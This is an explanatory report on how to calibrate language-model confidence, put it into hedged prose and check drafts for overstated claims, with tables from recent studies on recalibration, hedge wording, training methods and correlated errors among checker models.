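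In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers without special knowledge of the spine judged the 30 least certain cases, about 5% of the test set. Each answered first, and if their answer differed from the system's, they saw the system's reasons and could change it. All 20 were more accurate after seeing the reasons, and on average they did better than the system alone. How often they changed their answer depended on whether the system was right, which suggests that they weighed the reasons rather than simply accepting the system's answer.

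The study can't show how much the reasons contributed, because participants saw them only when the system disagreed, and no comparison group learned of the disagreement without the reasons. Spine specialists might also have gained less. Still, a pure wrapper could use the idea, since asking a model for the best argument on each side requires only text input and output.

### When the topic, the users or the model changes

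All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the checked ones, and they hold only on average over that source. Suppose 80% of the ministry's questions are clinical and the model is right on 96% of them, while the other 20% are economic and it is right on 66%. Overall it is right 90% of the time, as promised, but the economists get much less reliable answers. If half of next month's questions are economic, the overall figure drops to 81%, even though the model has not changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes later work that extends claim removal to guarantees for separate groups of questions, which would help with the gap between clinical and economic accuracy.

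The second problem can be partly fixed when only the mix of questions changes. The ministry would have predicted the 81% if it had given more weight to its past economic claims. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this works only if the old record covers the new kinds of question and the chance of being right on each kind stays the same. Reweighting can't help if economists start asking about a policy that was absent from the record.

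Shen took thresholds that kept errors within 20% on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA. With raw scores, all five models he reports exceeded that limit. Qwen2.5 14B was wrong on 21.3% of the answers it gave, Gemma 3 12B on 32.6% and Llama 3.1 8B on 49.6%. Fitting a new temperature for TruthfulQA lowered Gemma 3 12B's error rate to 20.9%, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate stayed near 50% because its scores hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

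Recalibration can make scores worse in a new setting. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted several corrections on one set of maths questions and used them on another. One correction worked well on the original questions, but on the new set its calibration error was larger than that of the raw token probabilities. Another stayed reliable, even when the language of the questions changed, but the formal guarantee no longer applied to either.

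A new model version poses the same problem, and the ministry may not notice it, because the supplier can replace the model without changing the ministry's software. Chen and colleagues tested a severe case by setting the threshold for claim removal on answers from GPT-4 and then applying it to answers from Qwen3 4B. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and most of all on maths problems. Some ways of scoring claims seemed to withstand the change, but they removed many more true claims and did not hold up consistently with other models.

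Chen and colleagues also replaced some of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, to imitate a model that has started to invent more claims. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored that share, but only by raising the threshold so high that many more answers came out empty.

Retraining a model may do less harm to an existing confidence estimator when it changes the model less. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate companion model to estimate another model's confidence, then reused it on retrained versions of that model. With one retraining method, the companion improved both calibration and AUROC at all three stages tested. With a second method, which taught the model to reason about its own confidence and changed its internal workings more, the benefit became less consistent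 as training went on.

Sharing a correction between models is no safer. On the 14 combinations of model and task where temperature scaling was feasible, Shen got an average calibration error of 0.157 with one temperature for all of them, 0.155 with one for each task, and 0.072 with one for each combination. The ministry should therefore log which model version produced each claim and, after every update, check a fresh sample before reusing the old formula or threshold.

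### Combining recalibration with changes inside the model

A single formula can't improve the ranking, so any improvement has to come from better scores. One way to get them may be to change the model itself. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tried this in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, using seven openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. An ambiguous sentence such as "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. The researchers compared the models' activations for ambiguous sentences with those for clearer rewrites, and treated the average difference as a direction that represents ambiguity.

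An ambiguity direction in a model's activations can be used in two ways. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model answers, without changing the weights. DART retrains the model and discourages changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. On a set of open questions, with confidence measured from token probabilities, steering reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.543 to 0.458, ordinary retraining reduced it to 0.127, and DART reduced it to 0.090.

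Nikas and colleagues then added temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration. Recalibration alone removed much of the calibration error. Combining it with either kind of retraining often helped further, though the gains were not reliably additive.

The result was weaker for steering. The researchers also measured how useful the confidence scores were for deciding when to act on an answer. After recalibration, steering still improved this measure for Llama 3.3 70B, but not for the other six models. For those six, steering probably mostly shifted the level of confidence, which a formula with one or two parameters can do without access to the model's activations.

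## How is a confidence score turned into well-hedged prose, and would training do it better?

Once the ministry has a corrected score for a claim, it still has to put that score into words. A rewriter needs a phrase that makes readers think of roughly the right probability, and it has to add the phrase without changing what the sentence claims. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a layer that attempts both for short answers. The layer, known as RALC, works as follows:

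1. A program asks the model the same question 20 times, groups the answers by meaning and keeps one answer from the largest group. If that group holds 14 of the 20 answers, the confidence is 0.70.
2. Platt scaling, fitted on past answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong, corrects the confidence, for example to 0.55.
3. The program searches a list of hedges for the five that sound closest to the corrected confidence.
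4. An editor model receives the answer and the five hedges, with an instruction to adjust the tone and preserve the meaning.

The layer can also start from token probabilities, or from how certain the original wording sounds, but repeated answers gave the best results.

Because readers disagree about words, RALC treats confidence as a spread of plausible probabilities. It describes the spread with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, α and β:

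mean = α ÷ (α + β)

concentration = α + β

The mean is the typical reading, and a higher concentration means the readings are closer together. For 14 matching answers out of 20, α is 14 and β is 6, so the mean is 0.70 and the concentration is 20. To correct the mean to 0.55 while keeping the concentration at 20, the program sets α to 11 and β to 9. Yeh and colleagues correct only the mean because past outcomes can show that 0.70 was too high, but not how much readers should agree.

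Each hedge in the list has its own Beta distribution. A language model wrote up to 20 sentences containing the hedge, based on templates such as "The medication is effective in treating the disease." Three small language models then each scored every sentence three times for how certain it sounded. To find a match, the program shortlists the 30 hedges with the closest means, then keeps the five whose whole distributions are most similar. This is slightly artificial, since the distribution being matched describes how consistently the model answers, while a hedge's distribution describes how certain the phrase sounds to readers.

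### Results in and outside the fitted data

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on five open models from different families, with 7 to 31 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, which asks about a supplied passage. They fitted the correction on the first 30% of each question set and tested it on the rest. The table shows results averaged over the five models, with repeated answers as the confidence signal. Both measures apply to how certain the final wording sounds.

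| Question set | Measure | Plain answer | Model told to hedge | RALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Calibration error | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| MMLU | AUROC | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Calibration error | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| TruthfulQA | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Since Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, the better ranking must come from the repeated answers, which contain information that the original wording lacked. The ranking is still weak, with an AUROC of 0.66 at best.

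The instruction to hedge might work better with other models. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that a similar instruction lowered GPT-5 mini's calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.48 to 0.34 but barely helped the open model gpt-oss-120b.

Yeh and colleagues also tried giving the editor model the two Beta parameters without any hedges. The model preserved the content equally well, but its wording followed the score less closely, so the list of hedges seems worth building.

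The paper also reports gains in "faithfulness", but it uses the word differently from Yona and colleagues. It measures how far readers would have to revise their belief in an answer after learning whether it was right, with a larger penalty when readers agree about what the wording means. RALC cut this error by about 66% on SQuAD and TruthfulQA when it used repeated answers as its confidence signal. For MMLU, the paper's summary gives a 22% cut, but its results for individual models imply about 40%. GPT-OSS-20B's error on MMLU roughly doubled when RALC used either of the other two signals.

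The next table shows the average reduction in calibration error when the researchers fitted the correction on one set of questions and used it on another.

| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Calibration improved in every case, but the correction fitted on MMLU removed only about half as much of SQuAD's error as the one fitted on SQuAD itself. Some corrections fitted on a different dataset worked better than the one fitted on the target dataset. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a dataset with only mild overconfidence produces a weak correction, so one with more overconfidence can produce a better one. This explanation is incomplete, because SQuAD and TruthfulQA had the same average overconfidence by this signal, yet the correction from one worked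 half as well on MMLU as the correction from the other.

The models were overconfident on all three question sets, so every correction moved their confidence in the right direction by lowering it. A ministry that fitted its correction on questions like these and then used it where its model was underconfident should expect worse hedging.

The study's main weakness is that no people read the rewritten answers. The three small models that scored the hedges also scored the results, so the test would miss any scoring error that all three shared. Their scores correlated at about 0.85 with human ratings from Tao and colleagues' dataset, but their prompt included sample ratings from the same source. A high correlation also wouldn't reveal a constant shift, such as scoring every phrase ten points too high.

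### What number does "likely" stand for?

Language models seem to take some expressions of probability to mean higher probabilities than people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to give higher numbers for the rest.

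Models and people differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The average of 37 is itself misleading, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about 50%. If a layer relies on a model's reading and writes "possible" to convey even odds, some readers will think the event almost certainly won't happen. In general, if a layer assigns hedges higher probabilities than people do, the phrases it chooses will sound less confident to people than its scores warrant.

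The average probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. A layer that assumes the two add up to 100% would therefore suit models better than human readers.

Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research that found another distortion. Models interpret a phrase such as "probably" as more certain when it is attached to a statement they treat as true than when it is attached to one they treat as false. People do this too, but much less. Yeh and colleagues partly avoided the problem by scoring hedges in sentences that nobody could check. But their final test used real answers, and the only safeguard there was an instruction to ignore outside knowledge.

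Human ratings of certainty are noisy. Tao and colleagues had four models write sentences at five levels of certainty, then paid online workers to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings each. Some workers gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer, though the instructions called for 0. The researchers identified workers who had followed that rule, took their average rating at each level, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from it. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the minimum of three ratings needed for the final set.

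This filter removes careless answers, but it also removes readers who sincerely take a phrase to mean something unusual, so the dataset makes readers look more alike than they are. Even on this set, GPT-5's estimates typically missed the human average by about 14 points when the researchers asked it directly for a score, and by about 17 points with Yona and colleagues' prompt. A small program that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings missed by about 7 points. It also runs on a local machine at almost no cost, so a layer could practically use it to check its own wording.

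The same hedge can mean different things in different contexts. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, point out that "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" express different degrees of certainty. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate phrases out of context, and their ratings were too inconsistent to use. Rabaey and colleagues therefore had four language models read pairs of sentences from chest X-ray reports and choose the one that sounded more certain. They used a rating system designed for competitive games to rank 42 hedges from 34,440 of these comparisons.

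Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases, with example sentences, and agreed with the ranking on 78% of them on average. Individual agreement ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing phrases may be easier than assigning them probabilities, but a layer still needs the probabilities. Rabaey and colleagues set probabilities for the top and bottom phrases with help from two radiologists, then fitted a curve between them. The method also found hedges that an ordinary word list would miss. The most common one in the reports was "or", as when a radiologist names two possible causes of the same shadow.

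### Recalibrating the phrases themselves

Radiologists rarely write down a probability that a formula could correct. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for recalibrating the phrases they use to express certainty instead. The method represents each phrase as a Beta distribution, based on a survey of how radiologists interpret it. In the paper's examples, "maybe" is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 50%, and "likely" is Beta(4, 1), with a mean of 80%.

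The next step compares past reports with what the patients turned out to have. For every pair of phrases, a program calculates how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other. It then looks for the set of replacements that reduces the error most without greatly changing how often each phrase appears. This is a form of optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about finding the most efficient way to move quantities from one arrangement to another. The program produces simple instructions, such as "change 30% of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'".

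A radiologist's choice of phrase can affect treatment. In an example from MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists' diagnostic reports*, "possible pneumonia" may lead a doctor to order another scan, while "likely pneumonia" may lead to antibiotics straight away. Radiologists also differ widely in the uncertainty terms they use. According to Health Imaging, Andrew Callen and colleagues found "substantial heterogeneity" in these terms across 642,569 report summaries by 171 radiologists.

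Replacing phrases has the same limit as recalibrating scores. Suppose a radiologist writes "likely pneumonia" in 100 reports and 71 of the patients have it. If "likely" means 80% and "maybe" means 50%, changing 30 of the reports to "maybe" brings the average stated probability down to the correct 71% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). But the replacement rule doesn't specify which 30 to change. If the radiologist picks them at random, about 71% of the patients in each group will have pneumonia, which is too few for "likely" and too many for "maybe". RALC has a separate score for each answer, which can provide a better basis for choosing. Yeh and colleagues also criticise the phrase-by-phrase approach for ignoring how several hedges in one sentence affect each other.

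### Rewriting a paragraph with three claims

RALC's tests used answers of one sentence at most. A paragraph of analysis is harder, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ministry's model writes:

"The new operating theatres will open by March. Waiting times for cataract surgery will fall by December, because the hospitals will fill their surgical vacancies by June."

The corrected confidence is 0.95 for the theatres, 0.70 for the waiting times and 0.40 for the vacancies. The probability term that matches each score depends on the scale. The scale in the last column is from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, which bases its terms on research into how people interpret them.

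| Claim | Confidence | ICD 203 | IPCC | Terms based on readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatres open by March | 0.95 | almost certain | very likely | certain |
| Waiting times fall by December | 0.70 | likely | likely | likely |
| Vacancies filled by June | 0.40 | unlikely | about as likely as not | somewhat doubtful |

Suppose the ministry chooses the ICD 203 terms. The first claim is easy: "The new operating theatres will almost certainly open by March." The second becomes "Waiting times for cataract surgery are likely to fall by December." For the third, the program writes "The hospitals are unlikely to fill their surgical vacancies by June." Each sentence now matches its score, but joining the last two again gives:

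"Waiting times for cataract surgery are likely to fall by December, because the hospitals are unlikely to fill their surgical vacancies by June."

This is absurd because the reason now counts against the conclusion. The same can happen with any claim scored below 50%, since "unlikely" turns it into a claim that the opposite will probably happen. Writing "may fill" would fix the grammar, but the reader wouldn't know that filling is unlikely.

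The scores themselves are also hard to reconcile with the argument. Even if filling the vacancies were certain to shorten waiting times, it would account for only 0.40 of the 0.70. The other 0.30 would have to come from the 0.60 chance that the vacancies stay open. Waiting times would then need at least a 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 50% chance of falling without the new surgeons, which is hardly what "because" suggests. If shorter waits really do depend on the surgeons, the conclusion can't be more probable than 0.40, and the second sentence should read:

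"Waiting times for cataract surgery will fall by December only if the hospitals fill their surgical vacancies by June, which is unlikely."

To write this, an editor has to see the whole argument and know that the conclusion depends on the vacancies. A program that matches hedges to scores one claim at a time doesn't have that information.

The same paragraph can go wrong in simpler ways. The three scores average 0.68, so an editor with only one score for the whole text might put "probably" in front of every claim. That would cast needless doubt on the claim about the theatres and make the one about the vacancies sound likely. If the program scores whole sentences, it might write that waiting times "will probably fall by December, because the hospitals will fill their surgical vacancies by June". This hedges the wrong claim and still states the weakest one, about the vacancies, as fact.

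An editor can also change the meaning while trying to soften the tone. "Waiting times will fall slightly" sounds more modest than the original, but it is just as certain and adds a claim about the size of the fall. Yeh and colleagues used a program to check whether the original answer implied the rewritten one, but gave half marks when the program found neither agreement nor contradiction. A team that rewrites policy briefs should use a stricter test.

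### Training a model to hedge

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trains the model itself to hedge. Its method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), builds training examples with a procedure much like RALC's. For each of 5,654 factual questions from PopQA, a program collects ten answers from the model and measures how often the others contradict each one. It converts that consistency into a hedge, and a second model adds the hedge to the answer. The researchers then train the original model on its own hedged answers. Nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong, because the hedges represent the model's consistency.

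The study trained three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, OLMo 2 13B, the corrected faithfulness score on new PopQA questions rose from 0.52 to 0.78 after training, while prompting the model to hedge raised it to only 0.58. The trained model scored almost as high on two other sets of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, and by up to 6.9 points compared with prompting for hedges. A version of FUT that needs fewer resources, which adds a sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer, was slightly less faithful.

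Some of the trained model's answers were strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge may match the model's consistency, but "I don't know" would be more useful to a reader. FUT also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes repeatedly, and after training the model's output will describe that wrong answer as "certain".

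In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give each sentence a numerical confidence score. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and a program rewards some more than others. The model earned more reward when its scores matched how consistent its answers were, when the scores were calibrated, and when its answers were correct and in the right format.

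The "metacognitive" part rewards the model for knowing how well it has done. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful, and a program compares the prediction with the true share:

self-judgement = 1 − (predicted share − true share)²

If an answer is more faithful than average, the program multiplies the part of its reward above the average by 1 plus an accuracy figure, which is 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted and true shares. A perfect prediction doubles that part of the reward. If the model predicts 90% and the true share is 50%, the figure is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 and the multiplier is 1.84, so the bonus changes little unless the prediction is far off.

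After training, a separate model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) rewrites the answers with hedges that match their confidence scores. Liu and colleagues kept this step separate so that an operator can change the style or audience without retraining the model. They used 2,000 PopQA questions for reinforcement learning and tested the models on ten varied datasets. The table shows average faithfulness, measured with a revised version of the corrected score, and accuracy.

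| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3 8B, faithfulness | Qwen3 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

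The paper claims an improvement of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, but that figure is for Qwen3 8B, where ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than no training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the improvement was 9%. FUT also looks weaker here than in its own study, especially on Qwen3 8B, where it cut accuracy by 17 points. The ten sets included long mathematical problems, which are very different from the short factual questions used in FUT's training.

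The last two rows show that rewriting loses almost nothing if the scores are good. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to FUT's at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability.

### When a team can choose training

Training clearly beats prompting on faithfulness. It is unknown whether it also beats a layer like RALC, because Yeh and colleagues measured agreement with the truth, not faithfulness, and neither training study included a layer that samples answers and rewrites them. Such a layer could do as well, because FUT's examples are faithful by design and the trained model only learns to imitate them. An operator could run the procedure that produces those examples on each new question and get the hedges without training. FUT uses training because the procedure needs many model calls, which is a lot of computation for interactive use. That could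 be acceptable for the ministry, which may produce only a few briefs a week.

A team that buys access to a model can train it only if the supplier offers fine-tuning as a service. FUT might work through such a service, since it needs only a file of example answers. Metacognitive feedback changes how the training algorithm calculates rewards, which normally requires control of the model. With either method, the team would probably have to repeat the training when the supplier replaced the model.

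The alternative is to switch to an open model and train it. FUT took about 15 hours to generate its examples and two and a half hours to train a model on a single high-end graphics processor, so it needs only modest computing power. The loss of ability may matter more. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a MetaFaith prompt scored only 0.70 for faithfulness but answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% for the trained Qwen3 8B. A ministry that made this switch would get hedges that better reflect the model's uncertainty, but also nearly twice as many wrong answers.

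## Can a second pass catch overstated claims?

A hedge based on the model's own consistency can't correct a claim that the model repeats every time but its sources barely support. Catching that kind of overstatement requires a *checker*, a second model call or program that compares the claims in the finished draft with the evidence.

### From a sentence to a verdict

A full check has four steps:

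1. Extract the claims. A program splits the draft into sentences, and a model picks out those that say something checkable.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, in the documents the draft cites or through a wider search.
3. Test whether the evidence supports the claim at all.
4. Test whether the evidence supports the claim at the stated strength.

The ministry claims, without hedging, that waiving fees "increases" cataract surgery. Step 2 finds the systematic review, and step 3 passes the sentence because uptake did rise in the studies. Only step 4 catches the conflict with the low certainty rating. A checker that stopped at step 3 would correctly report that a real source agrees with the sentence, and the ministry would publish the overstatement with a citation.

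Some recent designs test a claim's evidence and its strength separately. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that review scientific papers, uses a judging model to mark whether the evidence supports each reviewer's claim and, separately, whether the claim's strength is accurate, overstated or understated. The "understated" label is useful in a checking layer because it lets the checker remove a needless hedge. *AutoVerifier* (2026) first matches claims with evidence, then in a separate step flags conclusions that go beyond the data, claims that omit acknowledged limitations, and projections presented as established results.

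Overstatement is a matter of degree, which makes step 4 hard to automate and test. For *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated) against evidence from the rest of the paper, both with and without peer reviewers' comments. The researchers averaged these scores and measured how closely other models agreed with the average, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Among models without special training, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B did best, at 0.49. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on part of the collection raised its agreement from 0.32 to 0.58.

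These figures mostly measure how well one model can imitate a panel of others. Two researchers also rated 30 claims each, and their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62 on a different scale. That result is encouraging, but it is based on very few claims.

James and colleagues also rewrote a claim from a real paper several times and had their trained model score each version against the same evidence. A version that said "we formally prove" that a training method makes a model's representations "converge at the origin" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version that said "our observations suggest" that movement towards the origin is "one of several dynamics" scored 0.1. The second version both claims less and sounds less certain, so the example doesn't show that hedges alone change the score.

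A draft's own reasoning can mislead a checker. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that builds test tasks with reference answers from professional sources. To find faulty answers, a second worker derives each answer from the evidence without seeing the original analysis. The researchers tried replacing this worker with an inspector that saw both the analysis and the evidence. The inspector used the same model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and had the same budget. It found most of the numerical errors and missing evidence but missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

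The comparison covers only faults that the second worker had already found, so the inspector could not have found more of them. Even so, it suggests a better way to run step 4. The ministry's checker could read the systematic review and choose a verb from the GRADE template before it sees the draft. It would choose "may increase", and comparing that with the draft would show that "increases" is too strong.

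### Checking against documents

Asking a model to quote its sources makes checking easier, but a quotation often supports only part of a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to back each claim with an exact quotation. A judging model then checked whether the quotation supported every point of the claim. If it supported only some, the judging model also searched the other supplied sections. The table shows four of the models.

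| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most failures involved details that the quotation left out. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation gave no starting week. A checker that reads only the attached quotation would flag many sound claims, so it needs to search the whole document before marking a claim for hedging.

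The judge separately counted claims that overstated the strength of a recommendation, such as by using "must" where the guideline has "should". Across all 14 models, these made up 293 of 3,145 failures, or about 4% of all claims with an exact quotation (6% for Claude Opus 5). The true figures may be higher, because each failed claim received only one label, and a claim that both left out a detail and overstated the strength could be counted only as missing a detail. The conditions were also favourable, since the guidelines contained the answers and stated how strong each recommendation was, which few analysts' sources do.

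Numbers are easier to check than wording, and ordinary software can do some of the checking. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents, which can contain errors such as reporting a standard deviation as an average. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 102 numerical claims as traceable to the recorded results, and 91 of them were. A rule-based program that compared exact labels also accepted 52 of the 102, and 51 of those were traceable. The claims that both accepted included only about half of all the traceable ones, so the researchers suggest letting the program certify what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for a human.

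### Asking a model to review itself

If there are no documents to check against, a layer can prompt the underlying model to review its own draft. Two methods from 2023 showed promising early results. Self-Refine had a model criticise and revise its answers repeatedly, and its developers reported gains. Researchers at Meta introduced Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them separately and then revises the draft.

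Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, describes two later studies with less favourable results. One found that self-correction without outside feedback often made reasoning worse. The other found that models were poor at locating their mistakes but could fix them reliably once someone pointed them out.

A model may miss its own error because it would make the same one again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The researchers also had every model check the others' wrong answers, without saying which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, the odds that a model would accept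 a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the first answer did not solve this. When the models tried again without seeing their wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. Hiding a conclusion can stop it from influencing the checker, as in the VADE test, but it doesn't give the model an ability it lacks.

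Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. Their method has the model identify a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then look for that detail without knowing which answer the detail would support. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the first answer. A text checker could use the same idea, because "Did the studies take place in rural districts?" is easier to answer independently than "Is this paragraph correct?"

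Models that review their own answers aren't always too quick to accept them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that models detected between 10% and 82% of their own errors, and that models that detected more errors did not necessarily correct more. Operators therefore need to measure how well self-review works for their own model and kind of task.

### Bringing in a different model

Tanveer compared self-review with review by another model on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted each problem once and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones. The share of errors among accepted answers can be calculated from the published counts.

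| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Errors among accepted answers | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48% | 52 |
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 17% | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 29% | 64 |

Which reviewer is better depends on what happens to the rejected answers. If the model revises them automatically, false alarms can turn right answers into wrong ones. Gemini rejected 18 of its own right answers, then changed three of them, all to wrong answers. The outside reviewer caused no such errors. But if a human examines every rejected answer, self-review leaves fewer errors among the accepted ones, though the human has to read 59 cases instead of 28.

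In this small pilot, the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers could be due to chance, and 16% of the outside reviewer's replies were unreadable and counted as acceptances. A third reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems itself, and its reviews roughly doubled the computation without changing any answers.

A different model may also find different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also excluded one set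 of same-model records because of doubts about its origin, and describes the other same-model records as unverified.

An outside reviewer can accept a wrong draft even when it can answer the question correctly by itself. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) looked at questions that the reviewer had answered correctly alone and the other model had not. When reviewers saw their own answers again, they kept 467 of 468 right answers in mathematics and 449 of 493 on knowledge questions, but they kept only 306 and 218 when they saw the other model's answers. A layer could reduce this risk by having the reviewer answer first and then comparing the two answers.

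### What shared errors cost

Suppose the ministry runs 1,000 claims through a checker, and 200 of them are wrong. The checker flags 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. That is 120 wrong claims and 80 right ones, which leaves 80 errors among the 800 unflagged claims. The error rate among unflagged claims falls from 20% to 10%, but 40% of the flagged claims are right.

Now suppose the checker shares half of the errors. For example, both models may have learned the same outdated figure. The checker flags none of these 100 shared errors, but it still flags 60% of the other 100 wrong claims.

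| | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Right claims flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Share of flagged claims that were right | 40% | 57% |
| Errors among unflagged claims | 80 of 800 (10%) | 140 of 860 (16%) |

Adding a second checker helps much less when both checkers share errors with the underlying model. Suppose the second checker has the same detection rates as the first and, apart from any shared errors, makes its mistakes independently. With no shared errors, it would cut the error rate among unflagged claims from 10% to about 5%. If both checkers share the same 100 errors with the model, the rate falls only from about 16% to 15%. In either case, the second checker also flags another 72 correct claims.

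A test with planted errors can miss this problem, because the models would not necessarily make those errors themselves. The ministry could find that its checker catches 60% of planted errors but only 30% of the errors its model makes.

Models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

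Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so when one of them is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time. The ministry's assumption that half the errors are shared is therefore not especially pessimistic.

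Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three models, the result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had a lower correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5. This number measures how much separate information the votes contain and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

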